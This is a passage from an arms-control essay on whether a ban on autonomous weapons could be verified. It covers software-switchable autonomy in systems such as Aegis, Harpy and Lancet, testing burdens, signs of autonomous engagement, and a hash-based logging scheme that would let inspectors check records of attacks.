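If an autonomous mode requires only software, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon has one. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) raised this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, which considered how inspectors could enforce a treaty that would forbid autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may already find, follow, identify and rank targets, and control the attack once a person authorizes it. Making it fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program. A government could therefore secretly prepare an autonomous option for weapons that it had declared to be under human control.

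*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) suggests that the autonomous option might be little more than a checkbox on a screen. Arms inspectors usually count weapons or measure their visible features, and neither method would reveal such an option. No state would let foreigners read its weapons software. Even if one did, its engineers could change the program back within minutes of the inspectors' departure.

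All three researchers want a ban, and opponents of arms control often object that nobody could verify one. The researchers therefore had good reason to play down the verification problem, which makes their admission that it is severe somewhat more credible.

The argument fits Phalanx and Aegis very well. Phalanx has the same barrels, radar and computer in both modes. Even reading Aegis's software would not show an inspector which mode was in use, because one program runs every mode. The inspector would have to know which rules the captain had activated and which way the key was turned. But Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences of this kind from the ban if people supervised them, so the argument is strongest for weapons that the treaty would largely permit. They would still require such a system to wait for a human decision before firing whenever there was time, which an outsider would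 find very hard to check.

Mini Harpy would be more troublesome for such a treaty. It is built to attack, and two armies could own munitions that look the same even though only one army's have the autonomous option.

The argument fits Harop less well, because much of the difference between it and Harpy is a sensor. Harop would need a receiver that could locate radar signals to hunt radars on its own, and an inspector might find that physical part. To attack vehicles on its own, it would have to recognise them reliably in camera images. If SIPRI was right that some Harops could already attack air defences by themselves, the argument would apply to those versions.

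How much unused autonomy Lancet holds depends on how well it recognises targets. The switch Gubrud and Altmann describe makes a weapon autonomous only if the weapon can already identify and rank targets, a condition people often omit when they repeat the argument. A small change to the program could make Lancet autonomous if its software reliably finds vehicles in smoke, under trees and beside wreckage. If the software often fails, the same change would produce a drone that dives on debris, which lawyers might still call an autonomous weapon but few crews would want.

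How similar the two kinds of weapon look also depends on when someone observes them. Altmann and Sauer have in mind an inspector examining a parked drone. In flight, a radio-controlled drone has to receive commands, and it usually sends back video that an enemy may be able to detect. The absence of a signal can therefore suggest that a drone is operating autonomously, as it did over Zaporizhzhia, but does not prove it. The presence of a signal is even weaker evidence of human control, because a drone that selects its own targets may also send video.

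### From a mode to a usable capability

A mode that exists in software has little military use until somebody has tested it, crews trust it and there are targets it can handle. SIPRI similarly warned in 2017 that armed forces may be unwilling or unable to adopt a technology that works in research.

To train and test recognition software, developers need a great deal of data, such as images or signals of the target against many backgrounds and in different weather. SIPRI found that such data was scarce for many targets, especially people, and that governments often classified what existed, so developers could not share it. Developers may also be unable to predict how software that learns from examples will respond to something unlike its training data.

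Suppose a cautious military wants 95 per cent confidence that a seeker mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. By a rough calculation, it would have to test the seeker on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a single mistake. The RAF's 2005 trials of Brimstone involved 22 missiles. Testers wouldn't have to launch a missile each time, because an aircraft could carry the seeker over ordinary traffic and record what it would have attacked. But they would have to repeat much of the testing after a significant change to the software.

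Trust in an autonomous mode can take longer to build than the mode itself, as Patriot's early years showed. Switching modes quickly may also depend on much preparation. An Aegis crew that had not written and tested its rules beforehand would have much less usable autonomy than a prepared crew with the same software.

Gubrud and Altmann accept much of this. They expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in their autonomous mode, which a government would struggle to hide. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes combining inspections of weapons development and test sites with the intelligence that countries already gather on each other. Gubrud and Altmann think this would reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat.

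That is reasonable for a new fleet of autonomous combat aircraft, but less so for cheap drones. Developers can run recognition software on recorded video or in simulations, neither of which looks like a weapons test to outsiders. They can also experiment during a war, as Ukrainian officials say Russia did with its modified Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia.

A military that tolerates more mistakes also needs less testing. In the calculation above, if it accepted a 5 per cent error rate, it would need about 60 civilian vehicles without a mistake instead of 3,000. A state that fears defeat might well accept that rate. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes the attractions of autonomy for armies at war: a weapon can keep working after it loses its communications link and make up for a shortage of soldiers, and losing a cheap one matters little. Altmann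 and Sauer add that less scrupulous governments, and perhaps armed groups, could assemble crude autonomous weapons from existing technology. They also quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that a rival more willing to delegate decisions to machines might force the United States to reconsider its own restraint.

These are reasons to expect states to tolerate more error, but they don't show that any state has done so. The best evidence that one has is the 2024 Ukrainian quadcopter test, if Kokhanovskyy's account is right, but that mission was reportedly a one-off. By contrast, the US Army restricted Patriot's automatic fire in 2003 after a mistaken attack.

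A country defending its own territory may accept drones that miss, but drones that attack the wrong people may kill its own soldiers and citizens. An invader attacking a foreign city risks fewer of its own people. There is therefore more reason to expect crude autonomy in attacks deep in enemy territory, or from a government that cares little about civilians, than from states under attack in general.

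### What outsiders can learn about the mode in use

A single shot can sometimes prove that a weapon was in an automatic mode, but hardly ever that a person approved the attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes looking for reactions that seem too fast for a human. SIPRI cites a German active protection system that reportedly reacts in less than a millisecond, so nobody can have approved each shot. An observer could draw the same conclusion if a ship's gun opened fire a tenth of a second after its radar first detected a missile. A five-second delay would fit either mode, because a computer can also delay firing, and crews can set Phalanx to do so. But outsiders seldom know when the ship's radar detected the missile.

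Altmann's other sign of autonomous engagement is a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the attacker could plausibly have had operators for. If 12 groups of drones each turned towards a newly arrived vehicle within the same ten seconds, the attacker either had about 12 people controlling them or had let the drones choose their targets. This is weaker evidence when the targets are fixed, since one person could have entered all the coordinates before launch.

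Brochures are better evidence of what a maker wants buyers to believe than of what its weapon can do. In 2018 STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for Kargu-2, in a video that appeared to show the drone identifying a parked pickup truck and then hitting it. The video is ambiguous, because it also promoted attacks on coordinates that the operator had entered. After the UN report on Libya, the company's material limited autonomy to navigation and said that the operator carried out the strike. Bode and Watts think it most likely that STM changed the wording but not the technology. The timing supports this, though STM could have changed the software as well. Bode and Watts also quote evidence to a British parliamentary committee that makers stress autonomy when selling a weapon and play it down before international bodies. Comparing brochures from different years therefore helps.

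An exercise, unlike a brochure, can provide evidence that a military trusts a weapon's automatic mode. Altmann proposes requiring countries to accept foreign observers at manoeuvres and inspections of their bases. An observer who saw a crew repeatedly practising with the automatic setting would learn that it works at least well enough to train with, and how closely people supervise it. But a crew that stayed in manual throughout might be doing so only because observers were present, and could switch to automatic the next day.

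The strongest evidence would be a log made during the attack. Militaries already record many of their remotely controlled attacks, but they rarely publish the records, and a government that did so could alter them beforehand. The scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013, which Altmann described again in 2024, is meant to prevent this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
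2. A computer turns each record into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. An international organisation collects the codes, while the government keeps the records themselves.
4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because of suspicion. It recalculates the codes to check that nobody has altered anything.

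To tell whether a person could have chosen the target, inspectors would have to compare the time of the last human decision with the time a sensor first detected the target. A command given before the weapon fires isn't enough evidence, because turning an Aegis key to green also comes before the ship fires. If the decision came before detection, as when a crew launches a Harpy without a known radar in mind, nobody can have chosen that particular target. If it came afterwards, a person had the chance to choose the target, but the log doesn't show how carefully they looked. An approval half a second after the target appeared on the screen would suggest very little scrutiny.

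A matching code proves that a record has not changed since the computer made the code, but the record could have been false from the start. The scheme would also miss a weapon that a government had never registered. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating, test the equipment, and work out how to include automatic close-in defences.

Munitions that destroy themselves are harder to log. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, which requires a working link. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has locked a Lancet onto a truck, the station still has a record of the choice. But if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, inspectors cannot tell from the record whether the drone crashed or went on to find a target by itself. A treaty could require drones to abandon the attack in that case, but that is mainly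 when armies under heavy jamming want autonomy.
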